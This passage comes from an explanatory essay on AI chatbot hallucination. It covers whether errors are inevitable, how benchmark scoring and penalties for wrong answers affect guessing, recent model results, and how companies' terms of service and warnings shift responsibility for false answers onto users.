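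Whether errors are unavoidable in this game therefore depends on how many possibilities the algorithm has to consider. We can infer little about a chatbot's error rate from these results, because the algorithm may choose which valid text to produce. When a user asks for someone's birthday, a model that doesn't know the date can't switch to another valid answer, as the algorithm can with "24", so its only safe option is to abstain.

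### Generating text in one direction

Some critics attribute false statements to the way models generate text, one token at a time. Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, compares this with cloud storage that keeps the latest version of a file and silently deletes an earlier one, without checking whether the result still means what the users intended. Borrill argues that language models also proceed without this check, and likens their hallucinations to the false memories of patients with Korsakoff syndrome, who fill gaps in their memory without noticing.

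This argument has some merit. Once DeepSeek had started to expand PGGB with the word "Perfect", no continuation could have produced the right name. A model that cannot revise its text has to continue from its mistake or contradict itself. The argument is also supported by the earlier finding that an invented fact in a model's thinking makes a false final answer more likely.

But generating text in order doesn't by itself make errors unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala note that any distribution over whole texts can be written as a sequence of next-token probabilities. An error-free distribution would give "Perfect" no probability at the start of the answer. They acknowledge that limited computation may make such a distribution harder for real models to achieve, since they have to choose the first word before they have worked out the rest. OpenAI's earlier paper adds that people also speak one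 word at a time.

A model can also generate a draft, check it and then change its answer. DeepSeek-R1's letter count is a simple example of how intermediate steps can correct a weakness, and Kalai and colleagues reduced errors by having models compare two of their own answers and abstain if they disagreed. Borrill's main argument is an analogy, not an experiment on language models, and it concerns systems without a checking step, which gives developers a reason to add one.

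If a model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake each time, comparing its answers will not reveal the error. Checking them against a document can, if the document is right. The main obstacle in such cases is a lack of independent information, not the direction in which the model generates text.

### Indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a different argument in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, a bullshitter doesn't have to keep track of the truth to hide it. Hicks and colleagues argue that chatbots produce humanlike text without concern for truth, so their false statements are not malfunctions in which they misperceive something.

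This is a fair description of pretraining, which treats true and false sentences alike, but it fits later training less well because developers can reward correct answers and penalise false ones. The experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names also found internal signals that affect whether a model answers. Those signals show that a model's output can depend on information about whether it is likely to be right, though they do not prove that it cares about truth.

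Even if models are completely indifferent to truth, they could still be right most of the time, just as a thermometer is indifferent to the temperature but usually accurate. How often a model makes false statements depends on its training, the information available to it and whether it abstains from answering.

The choice of word also depends on the definition. Kalai and Vempala mention a usage in which a model "lies" if it contradicts its training data. By that definition, a made-up birthday can be a lie if the training data contains only facts, while Hicks and colleagues would call it bullshit. The disagreement matters for how people understand and talk about chatbots, but not for the error rate.

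### How abstention escapes the bounds

The simplest counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable is a program that never guesses. OpenAI's earlier paper describes one that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates, but it would be a poor chatbot because it would decline most requests.

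Suppose a model in the birthday example remembers every birthday in its training data and always abstains on the others. It makes no errors, but it abstains more often than the training text does, because that text gives a date in the roughly 20% of cases where the model has none. This makes $\delta$ about 20%, which is enough to cancel the singleton rate in the formula. The bound falls below zero, so the model's lack of errors is consistent with the singleton theorem.

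Pretraining alone would discourage such behaviour. A model that gave every date a probability of zero would have an infinite loss when the next text in the training distribution contained an unseen person's birthday. Spreading some probability over all the dates gives a much lower loss, but the model will then sometimes generate a wrong date.

Later training can use a different objective, which need not keep $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues write that models which have gone through it should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated. Calibration is usually desirable, but a large $\delta$ means only that the model's output no longer has the same frequencies as the training text. A model can abstain far more often than people do in that text and still estimate correctly how likely its answers are to be right.

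The difficult part is abstaining on the right questions, which models did only imperfectly in the abstention experiments. The theorems do not establish how many answerable questions a more cautious model must also decline.

### What the proofs imply for everyday use

There is a strong case that pretraining pushes models towards error. The proof explains why a model that fits its training text well will invent some arbitrary facts, and the results of the small experiments are broadly consistent with it. *Innovation* separates two consequences of Kalai and Vempala's bounds. A calibrated model must hallucinate if enough probability lies on facts it has not seen, and its hallucination rate will then be close to that probability. Both hold only while the model stays calibrated.

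The computability proofs show that, under their definitions, no model can answer every possible question correctly. This result is of limited use, since nobody needs a chatbot to compute every computable function. It also gives a developer no reason to expect an error rate of 10% rather than one in a million.

How often chatbots hallucinate in use depends on which questions people ask, what the model has stored, whether it can search, and how readily it declines to answer. When OpenAI measured long answers without browsing, hallucination rates varied far more between models and tests than one would expect if a fixed limit determined them. None of the theorems predicts the rate for a given model.

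Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". This version of the generation view is more modest than the one the title *Hallucination is Inevitable* suggests, and the evidence supports it better. Pretraining explains why a model starts out guessing, but whether it keeps guessing depends on later training and on the tests developers use to judge the results.

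## How should hallucination be measured?

Developers usually compare models by test scores, but two scores calculated from the same answers can rank models in opposite orders. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, one of which asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. O4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. O4-mini abstained on 2.6% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 63.2%.

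People who see hallucination as failed retrieval will look first at how often the model answers correctly, since that shows how often it retrieved the fact, while those who see it as a product of how text is generated will want to know what the model does when it has no right answer to give.

### Four scores from the same answers

Suppose a model gives $c$ right answers, $i$ wrong answers and $p$ partly right answers, and abstains $a$ times. (Some tests use "partly right" for an accurate reply at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8.) The total number of questions is $N = c + i + p + a$. Four common scores are:

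- Accuracy, $c/N$.
- Wrong answers as a share of all questions, $i/N$.
- Wrong answers as a share of non-correct responses, $i/(i+p+a)$. This leaves out the right answers and measures how often the model says something false when it doesn't give the right answer.
- Net score, $100(c-i)/N$. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many right answers as wrong ones.

SimpleQA has no partly right grade, so $p$ is zero in this comparison:

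| Score | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Wrong, share of non-correct responses | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| Net score | −4.8 | −56.2 |

Only accuracy favours o4-mini.

The term "hallucination rate" can mean either of the two middle scores. OpenAI uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, uses it for wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct. The difference is small for GPT-5-mini but can be very large for a model that knows a lot. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on the company's test. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions the model didn't get right, so it answered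 about 40% of all questions wrongly.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a model's best guess has a probability $q$ of being right. Under ordinary accuracy, a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0:

$\text{expected score for guessing} = q \cdot 1 + (1-q) \cdot 0 = q$

$\text{score for abstaining} = 0 \leq q$

Guessing therefore never lowers expected accuracy, and raises it whenever $q$ is above zero. Even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result: abstaining is always strictly worse than the best guess if a question has a finite number of plausible answers and one of them must be right, because the model has to give at least one of them a probability above zero.

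They then examined ten tests from popular leaderboards, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Only WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, gave any credit for "I don't know". Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so even here a model may score higher by making something up.

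Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration by asking models how confident they are. This is useful, but it doesn't replace a count of false answers. A model that always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated if all its answers are wrong and as badly calibrated as possible if they are all right.

### Choosing a penalty

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting $L$ points for each wrong answer and giving zero for an abstention. Guessing then pays only if

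$q - L(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad q > \frac{L}{1+L}$

| Penalty for a wrong answer ($L$) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. A penalty of 3 for wrong answers is equivalent to scoring 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

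No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but any penalty greater than zero fits that ranking. Even a net score with a penalty of 1 reflects a judgement that an answer with a 51% chance of being right is worth giving.

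Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which states the penalty for errors in the question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, much as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that wrong answers carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. O4-mini's earlier lead had therefore come from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge.

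The totals also suggest that GPT-5-mini had abstained on the right questions. It attempted about 62 more questions in every hundred and got about six more right, a success rate of roughly 9%. When it had been free to abstain, 43% of its answers were right. (This is only an estimate, because some of its other answers may have changed too.)

### Would a better score lead developers to reduce hallucinations?

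Kalai and colleagues also tested whether different scores would encourage a developer to adopt their agreement check, in which a model abstains if two of its own answers disagree.

In February 2026 they ran this agreement check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have since released stronger models, and the researchers used default settings without trying to make the comparison between companies fair. The experiment is a test of incentives, so the useful comparison is between each model's scores without and with the check:

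| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

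The first two columns are enough to calculate how many wrong answers the check removed. Without the check, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right and scored 0.43 with a penalty of 1, so it got 28% wrong. With the check, it got 61% right and 9% wrong. The check therefore removed 19 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost 10 right ones. A developer who adopted it would fall on an accuracy leaderboard, which counts only right answers, but would rise on one that used any penalty above roughly 0.5.

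With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score, even with no penalty. But with no penalty, abstaining could not help, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 in that case therefore shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, not that a model can abstain without lowering its score.

The second column also shows that a penalty can favour the check even if nobody tells the model about the penalty. An open rubric also lets the same model do well under several penalties, including none, so a developer doesn't have to choose between a high accuracy score and fewer false answers. Stating the penalty helped the models even without the check. For example, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

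The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still guessed too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

This is good evidence that ordinary accuracy scores can penalise a useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence that new scores would reduce hallucinations in the products people use, because the researchers did not train any models with open rubrics. Developers would also have to care about the new scores. The agreement check requires at least one extra answer and a comparison for every question.

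### Which model hallucinates least today?

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives two results, depending on which score is used. The test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software, and models answer from memory. The instructions in the original version stated that admitting not knowing was better than giving a wrong answer, but not how heavily wrong answers would be penalized. This is more guidance than SimpleQA gives, but less than an open rubric would.

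In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting had the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of its non-correct responses that were wrong answers, was therefore about 12/21, or 57%. (The published scores are rounded, so the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%.) Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

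Fable answered more questions correctly, while Carbon rarely gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. Carbon must have given up some right answers to achieve this. Its net score was no higher than the third-placed entry's 64, so it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

Suppose that Carbon got exactly half of them right. A 4% hallucination rate on the other half would mean wrong answers to 2% of all questions. The two models would then compare as follows:

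| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if half right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 50 |
| 1 | 67 | 48 |
| 3 | 43 | 44 |
| 9 | −29 | 32 |

Fable is the better choice for someone looking for leads to check, and Carbon is better for someone who acts on answers without checking them in a job where errors have serious consequences. The table somewhat overstates Fable's weakness at high penalties, because neither model's instructions mentioned these penalties and Fable might have abstained more if they had.

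A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the third-lowest rate on the test, 8%. OpenAI explains that when asked a question in Māori, for example, a small model that knows none of the language can say so, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. For example, Fable 5.2 might answer 79 questions correctly, answer 12 wrongly and leave 9 unanswered. If it then learned the answer to one of those 9, its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%), even though it gave one more right answer and no more wrong ones. The rate is also calculated over different questions for each model, because it includes only those the model didn't answer correctly. For a strong model, these tend to be the hardest ones.

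This affects rankings. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the company's Intelligence Index, and the share of non-correct responses that are not wrong answers counts for 5%. Learning that extra fact would add 0.10 points to Fable's index for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for hallucination, a net loss of 0.04. The loss would have been larger in the earlier version of the index that VentureBeat described, in which each score counted for 6.25%.

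The two hallucination rates have also moved in opposite directions recently. When the original test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and an accuracy of 36%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) put its hallucination rate at 48% of non-correct responses, which means it answered about 31% of all questions incorrectly. For September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, which works out to a net score of about 43 and wrong answers to 24% of all questions. Users who asked these questions would have seen fewer false answers from the newer model, despite its much higher hallucination rate.

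Part of the increase reflects more frequent guessing. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 9 points higher, and the two effects cancelled out in the net score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a similar tradeoff for another Claude model, Opus 5, which scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

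Google's models moved the other way, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the original questions to 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon on the new ones. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and added others, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the change in questions is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Within about a year, developers seem able to greatly change how readily a model guesses.

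Fable's scores also measure a service rather than a single model. Anthropic's software sends some requests that it flags for safety reasons to another Claude model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), this happened with 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Fable 5. The scores therefore reflect the mixture of models that customers of the same service get, but they are a less reliable measure of what one model's weights contain.

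### What these scores leave out

People rarely tell a chatbot how harmful a wrong answer would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use in this respect. A model could learn to abstain whenever it sees a scoring rule and still guess in ordinary conversations, which is a serious objection to using open rubrics alone. A developer can also run the test without any rule, or put clues about the stakes in the question and check whether the model abstains more when someone asks about an elevator than when someone is preparing a quiz. Such a test is harder to score because somebody has to decide how harmful each error would be.

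A model's error rate on short questions is also a poor predictor of how often its long answers contain errors. If an answer contains 20 claims and each has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false claim is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%. One developer could count false claims and report a hallucination rate of 2%, while another could count answers containing a false claim and report 33% for the same answers. A model can also reduce its rate per claim by adding obvious truths. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten true claims would halve the rate without removing either error.

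HalluHard, where answers contain cited claims, counts most errors per claim. Artificial Analysis instead gives a document no credit if it contains any material hallucination when it scores Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks. That is harsh, but it makes sense for a contract or court filing, where one invented clause or precedent can ruin the document. For a reading list, a rate per claim would be more informative.

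Long answers also express degrees of doubt, which the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" cannot capture. "I would guess 1962" tells a reader something different from "1962". In the grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published, a reply that admits not knowing but offers two possible names counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right. This is reasonable for a test of hallucination, since the reply signals doubt, but it ignores the value of a good hint. The graders are language models, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. These grading errors also reward models for answering confidently when they are uncertain.

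Penalties can make models abstain too much. On the original AA-Omniscience test, a model that declined every question would have had a net score of 0 and ranked fourth, behind three of the 36 real models. Jackson and colleagues say that no model did this, and the least willing model still attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole one. By the rule above, answering would then raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeded one in three. This would discourage useless caution, but it would also reward some answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

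A better way to check whether a model is too cautious is to find out what it could have answered. When Kalai and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to guess freely, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Some of the extra right answers were probably lucky guesses, but others may have been facts the model could recall and had been too cautious to give. Neither the net score nor the hallucination rate distinguishes a model that declines questions it could answer from one that declines only those it can't.

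The scores also don't show why an answer is wrong. A model that never stored the missing facts can get the same results on all four as a model that stored them but can't recall them. Telling the two apart requires something like the knowledge profiles of Calderon and colleagues or the repeated, reworded questions of Kim and colleagues.

### What a useful report on a model would contain

No single score can serve both the retrieval view and the generation view, but one set of questions can supply most of what each side needs. A developer who releases a model could publish:

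- The numbers of right, partly right and wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can calculate any of the four scores with the denominator they prefer.
- Results for the same questions without a scoring rule and with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The result without a rule shows how the model behaves by default, and the others show whether it can adjust to the stakes.
- The share of abstentions that become right answers when the model has to guess, compared with the share one would expect from luck.
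- The share of wrong answers that the model reliably corrects when it thinks first or gets the question in other words. This estimates how many errors come from failed recall.
- Results for the same questions with search on and off.
- For long answers, the share of false claims, the average number of claims and the share of answers with at least one serious error.

The experiments with search and rewording would be most useful to proponents of the retrieval view, because they show how many errors better access to facts could remove. The penalties and abstentions show how often the model guesses when it should not, which would matter most to proponents of the generation view. A deployer could use the same figures to choose a model. For example, an insurer that thinks one wrong answer cancels out three right ones would compare models at a penalty of 3, and might choose a different model from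 a company that wants ideas for a pub quiz.

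## What do the warnings say, and whom do they make responsible?

An insurer can choose the model that makes the fewest costly errors, but that model will still make some. Companies deal with these remaining errors partly through warnings. Users may see a short warning near the text box, they accept longer conditions in a contract, and the model may add a caveat to its answer, such as "I'm not a doctor".

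The line near the text box is a general warning. ChatGPT's has for some time read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and Claude and Google's Gemini have carried similar lines. The user has to work out which information is important and how to check it. The contract, not the warning, determines who pays if the user doesn't check.

A caveat in the answer could be more useful than either, because the model can attach it only to the claims that are doubtful. But if the model adds the same caveat to every medical answer, it is just repeating the general warning in a different place.

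### What users agree to

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users accept that output "may not always be accurate" and must evaluate it before they use or share it. They agree not to rely on it as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice, and they use it at their "sole risk". OpenAI also defines "Content" as what the user types and what ChatGPT returns, and makes the user responsible for all of it. If ChatGPT falsely states that a neighbour committed a crime and the user reposts the claim, the contract therefore makes the user responsible for it.

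Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) describe hallucination better, warning that outputs may be materially inaccurate even when their detail or specificity makes them look accurate. Claude's answer about PGGB, with its invented stock exchange listing, fits this description. Anthropic tells users not to rely on any output "without independently confirming" its accuracy. It prints its refusal to guarantee accuracy in capital letters and says it does so to make sure people see it.

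xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, uses the word itself. In a clause quoted by TechSpot, it warns that output may contain "hallucinations" because AI is "probabilistic in nature". Google's 2023 terms for its generative AI services warned users not to rely on them for medical, legal or financial advice.

The consumer contracts of three companies compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft Copilot |
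|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 8 October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Checking | Evaluate output before using or sharing it | Confirm accuracy independently before relying on output | Check information before deciding or acting |
| Uses the company warns against or forbids | Replacing professional advice; important decisions about other people | Buying or selling securities | Important advice |
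| Who covers the company's costs if someone else makes a claim over the user's use of the service | Users that are businesses | All users | All users |

OpenAI and Anthropic also limit how much they will pay. OpenAI's limit is what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months or 100 dollars, whichever is greater. Anthropic's limit is the same, except that it counts only the previous six months. Someone who pays 20 dollars a month and loses 5,000 dollars by relying on a tax rule the model invented could recover at most 240 dollars from OpenAI or 120 from Anthropic, and someone with a free account at most 100 from either. They might recover less, because both companies also exclude whole categories of loss. These limits apply only as far as local law allows, and OpenAI has separate terms for most of Europe.

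### "For entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft (2025) opens its terms for Copilot, its consumer chatbot, by welcoming people to "your personal AI companion". It later says that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that people should not rely on it for important advice. Yet the same terms cover shopping through Copilot and letting it carry out tasks on the user's behalf, and Microsoft makes the user solely responsible for the results of those tasks.

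Social media users ridiculed the clause in spring 2026. As Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026) reports, Microsoft called it "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing. The company said that the wording no longer reflected how people use Copilot and that the next update would change it.

The history supports this explanation of where "entertainment purposes" came from, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft kept the phrase. Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* also described the older services as "for entertainment purposes" and said users were not to seek "advice of any kind" from them. According to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, wording of this kind goes back to 2023. But when Microsoft rewrote the Copilot terms in October 2025 to make them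 "clearer and simpler", it kept "entertainment purposes" and added "only", while narrowing the warning from all advice to important advice.

On 10 April 2026 the clause was still on Microsoft's website. In August Microsoft began moving people with personal accounts to a new version of the Copilot app, and a new version of its general Services Agreement followed on 30 September. The summary of changes in *Updates* lists a new name for the Copilot section and a clarification of which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. It does not mention the entertainment clause, which is in the separate Copilot terms.

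If Microsoft deleted the ridiculed entertainment clause, it would still make no promises about Copilot's answers, and users would still bear the risk. The Services Agreement also has a more ordinary warning, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft alters terms of service*, that AI services are not substitutes for professional advice. The entertainment clause is unusual because it contradicts the product's purpose. Someone using Copilot to compare pensions can follow a warning to check its answers before acting, but not one that says to use it for entertainment only.

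### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI's guidelines, the *Model Spec*, rank a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. A caveat therefore doesn't make a wrong answer better than no answer, whereas the contract's one general warning covers every wrong answer, however confident. The ranking is a goal that OpenAI's models don't always meet, as o4-mini's frequent guessing on SimpleQA showed.

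In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also counts needless caveats as a fault. A caveat on every answer doesn't help the reader tell which answers are doubtful. Anthropic therefore wants fewer blanket warnings in Claude's answers, but it keeps a very broad one in its contract.

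Blanket warnings have nearly vanished from medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. Medical disclaimers appeared in 26% of the 2022 models' answers to health questions, but in less than 1% of the 2025 models' answers. For images, the share fell from nearly 20% in 2023 to about 1%.

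The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the model acknowledged that it was not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor did not count, and presumably neither did expressing doubt about a particular diagnosis. The results therefore show that a standard phrase disappeared, but they don't show that the models became worse at expressing uncertainty. The models that read images more accurately also tended to give fewer disclaimers, as we would expect if the models, or the people training them, dropped the phrase as the answers improved. But even an accurate model misreads some scans, and a patient can't tell from a reading without caveats whether it is one of the wrong ones.

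Companies have not relaxed their contracts in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes OpenAI's October 2025 change to its usage policies, which say users may not use its services for tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Some lawyers took this for a ban on legal advice, but ChatGPT kept drafting contracts for anyone who asked. The restriction applied to what users may do with the answers, and OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaves.

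### One wrong answer about a refund

Suppose a furniture shop's website has a chatbot that runs on a model the shop pays a provider to use. A customer asks how long they have to return a sofa for a full refund. The chatbot answers "30 days", but the shop's policy allows 14. On day 20 the customer asks for a refund, and the shop refuses.

The shop can point out that a line under the chat window advised the customer to check important information, and that the returns page had the right number. It can also say that it did not build the model and could not have predicted this answer.

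The provider can point to its contract with the shop. Law Insider's *Common use of Notice to Users Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from an Anthropic services agreement that requires the business customer to warn its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make a business customer responsible for all activities under its account. If the shop bought its chatbot from a software company, there may be another contract in between. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements in which the software company's customer acknowledges much the same warning. Each business can pass the warning on to the next until it reaches the person who wanted to return the sofa, who cannot pass it on.

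That person could have opened the returns page. It is less clear that they should have had to, since they had asked about the shop's own rule and received an answer on the shop's own website. Someone who reads both the answer and the page may also wonder which is out of date. And if the question had been about a sofa with a torn cover, the page might not have mentioned it, leaving nothing to check the answer against.

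It would be natural to blame whoever caused the error, but several causes produce the same "30 days":

- The shop never connected the chatbot to the returns page, or connected last year's version. The shop caused this error and could repair it in minutes.
- The model received the current page and misread it. The shop might have caught this by testing, but only the provider can change how the model reads.
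- The model received no page and guessed. The shop left the gap, and the provider supplied a model that fills gaps with plausible numbers.

Distinguishing these cases requires the chatbot's logs, which the customer cannot see. The warning under the chat window is identical in all of them.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in 2026 for treating an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it. The shop would then owe the customer what its chatbot promised, much as it would if a sales assistant had said "30 days" at the till. The customer would not need to know what went wrong inside the system. The shop could try to recover the money from the provider, if their contract allowed it.

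The shop is a better party than the customer to bear the loss first, because it decided to let a chatbot answer questions about refunds. It can also test the chatbot with 20 common questions, restrict the subjects it covers or switch it off, and the customer can do none of these. This arrangement can still be hard on a small shop, which pays for an error in a model it could neither inspect nor change, under a contract it had no power to negotiate. But two businesses are better placed than a business and a shopper to settle how much of the loss the provider should repay. EM Law (2026), a British law firm, likewise considers specific AI disclaimers useful between businesses but much harder to rely on against consumers, whose legal rights a contract cannot remove.

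OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer of the ChatGPT app, so the user is the only other party that the terms can make responsible.

### When it makes sense to leave checking to the user

A defender of the warnings can reply that the refund example unusually favours the user. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents knows where to look them up and has a professional duty to do so. A programmer can run the code. For such users, a warning describes a sensible division of labour, in which the model drafts quickly and a person who understands the subject decides what to keep. The lawyer Brenda Leong told Bloomberg Government that people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser".

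No provider of a general tool could guarantee that every statement is correct. People ask ChatGPT about train times, dead languages and the returns policies of shops that OpenAI knows nothing about, and some of the correct answers change overnight. A provider that had to pay for every error might restrict its model to a few safe subjects, and users would lose many correct answers.

These are good reasons not to hold providers responsible for everything, but weaker reasons to use the same warning everywhere. EM Law advises business customers to consider how they will use the tool. A company that wants help with internal documents may reasonably agree to check them itself, while one that relies on AI for healthcare or regulatory compliance will probably need stronger protection from its supplier. The firm also suggests that the supplier of a tool meant to excel in one niche should arguably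 promise more than the supplier of a general one. By that reasoning, a shop's own customer chatbot should meet a higher standard than ChatGPT on questions about the shop.

Even capable users have limited time. If an answer is wrong with probability $e$, acting on a wrong answer costs $L$, and checking costs $k$ and always reveals the error, then checking is worthwhile only if

$eL > k$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrong answer from the sofa shop's chatbot costs a customer 200 dollars, and that finding and reading the policy takes 5 dollars' worth of time. If 5% of answers are wrong, the expected loss from not checking is 10 dollars, so customers should check. If the shop improves the chatbot until only 1% are wrong, the expected loss falls to 2 dollars, and a sensible customer stops checking. Among 10,000 customers, 100 will still lose 200 dollars each, or 20,000 dollars in total.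 The shop might have prevented most of that loss with an afternoon of testing.

A general warning to check every answer therefore becomes less reasonable as the model improves. A targeted warning can do better. Suppose the chatbot flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers as doubtful, and those contain 80 of the 100 errors. The expected loss is then 16 dollars on each flagged answer, which makes checking worthwhile, and about 44 cents on each of the others. Customers who check only the flagged answers would catch 80% of the errors while checking 10% of the answers. Such a flag would help users far more than another sentence in the contract, and the provider is usually the one who can build it.

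Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe a related problem they call the accuracy paradox. As a system gets better at producing text that looks authoritative, people may rely on it less critically, and the remaining errors become more dangerous. This is a legal and philosophical argument, not a measurement, but the arithmetic suggests some of that reliance would be rational. Li and colleagues want systems that express uncertainty and rules that do not treat accuracy as the only goal.

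### A defect to repair or a risk to warn of

The contracts contain traces of both views of hallucination. OpenAI attributes errors to the probabilistic nature of machine learning, which is a version of the generation view. It also says that its browsing feature may include material from third-party services, for which it takes no responsibility. Microsoft warns that Copilot's sources may be unreliable and that it does not control what Copilot finds on the internet, which is closer to the retrieval view. The companies thus attribute generation errors to the nature of the technology and retrieval errors to other people's web pages, without accepting in either case that they should have done better.

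On the retrieval view, a false answer looks like a defect, and someone can repair it by adding the missing page or updating the outdated database. A warning is reasonable in the meantime, but a shop has a poor excuse if it learns that its chatbot quotes last year's policy and relies on the warning instead of fixing the problem.

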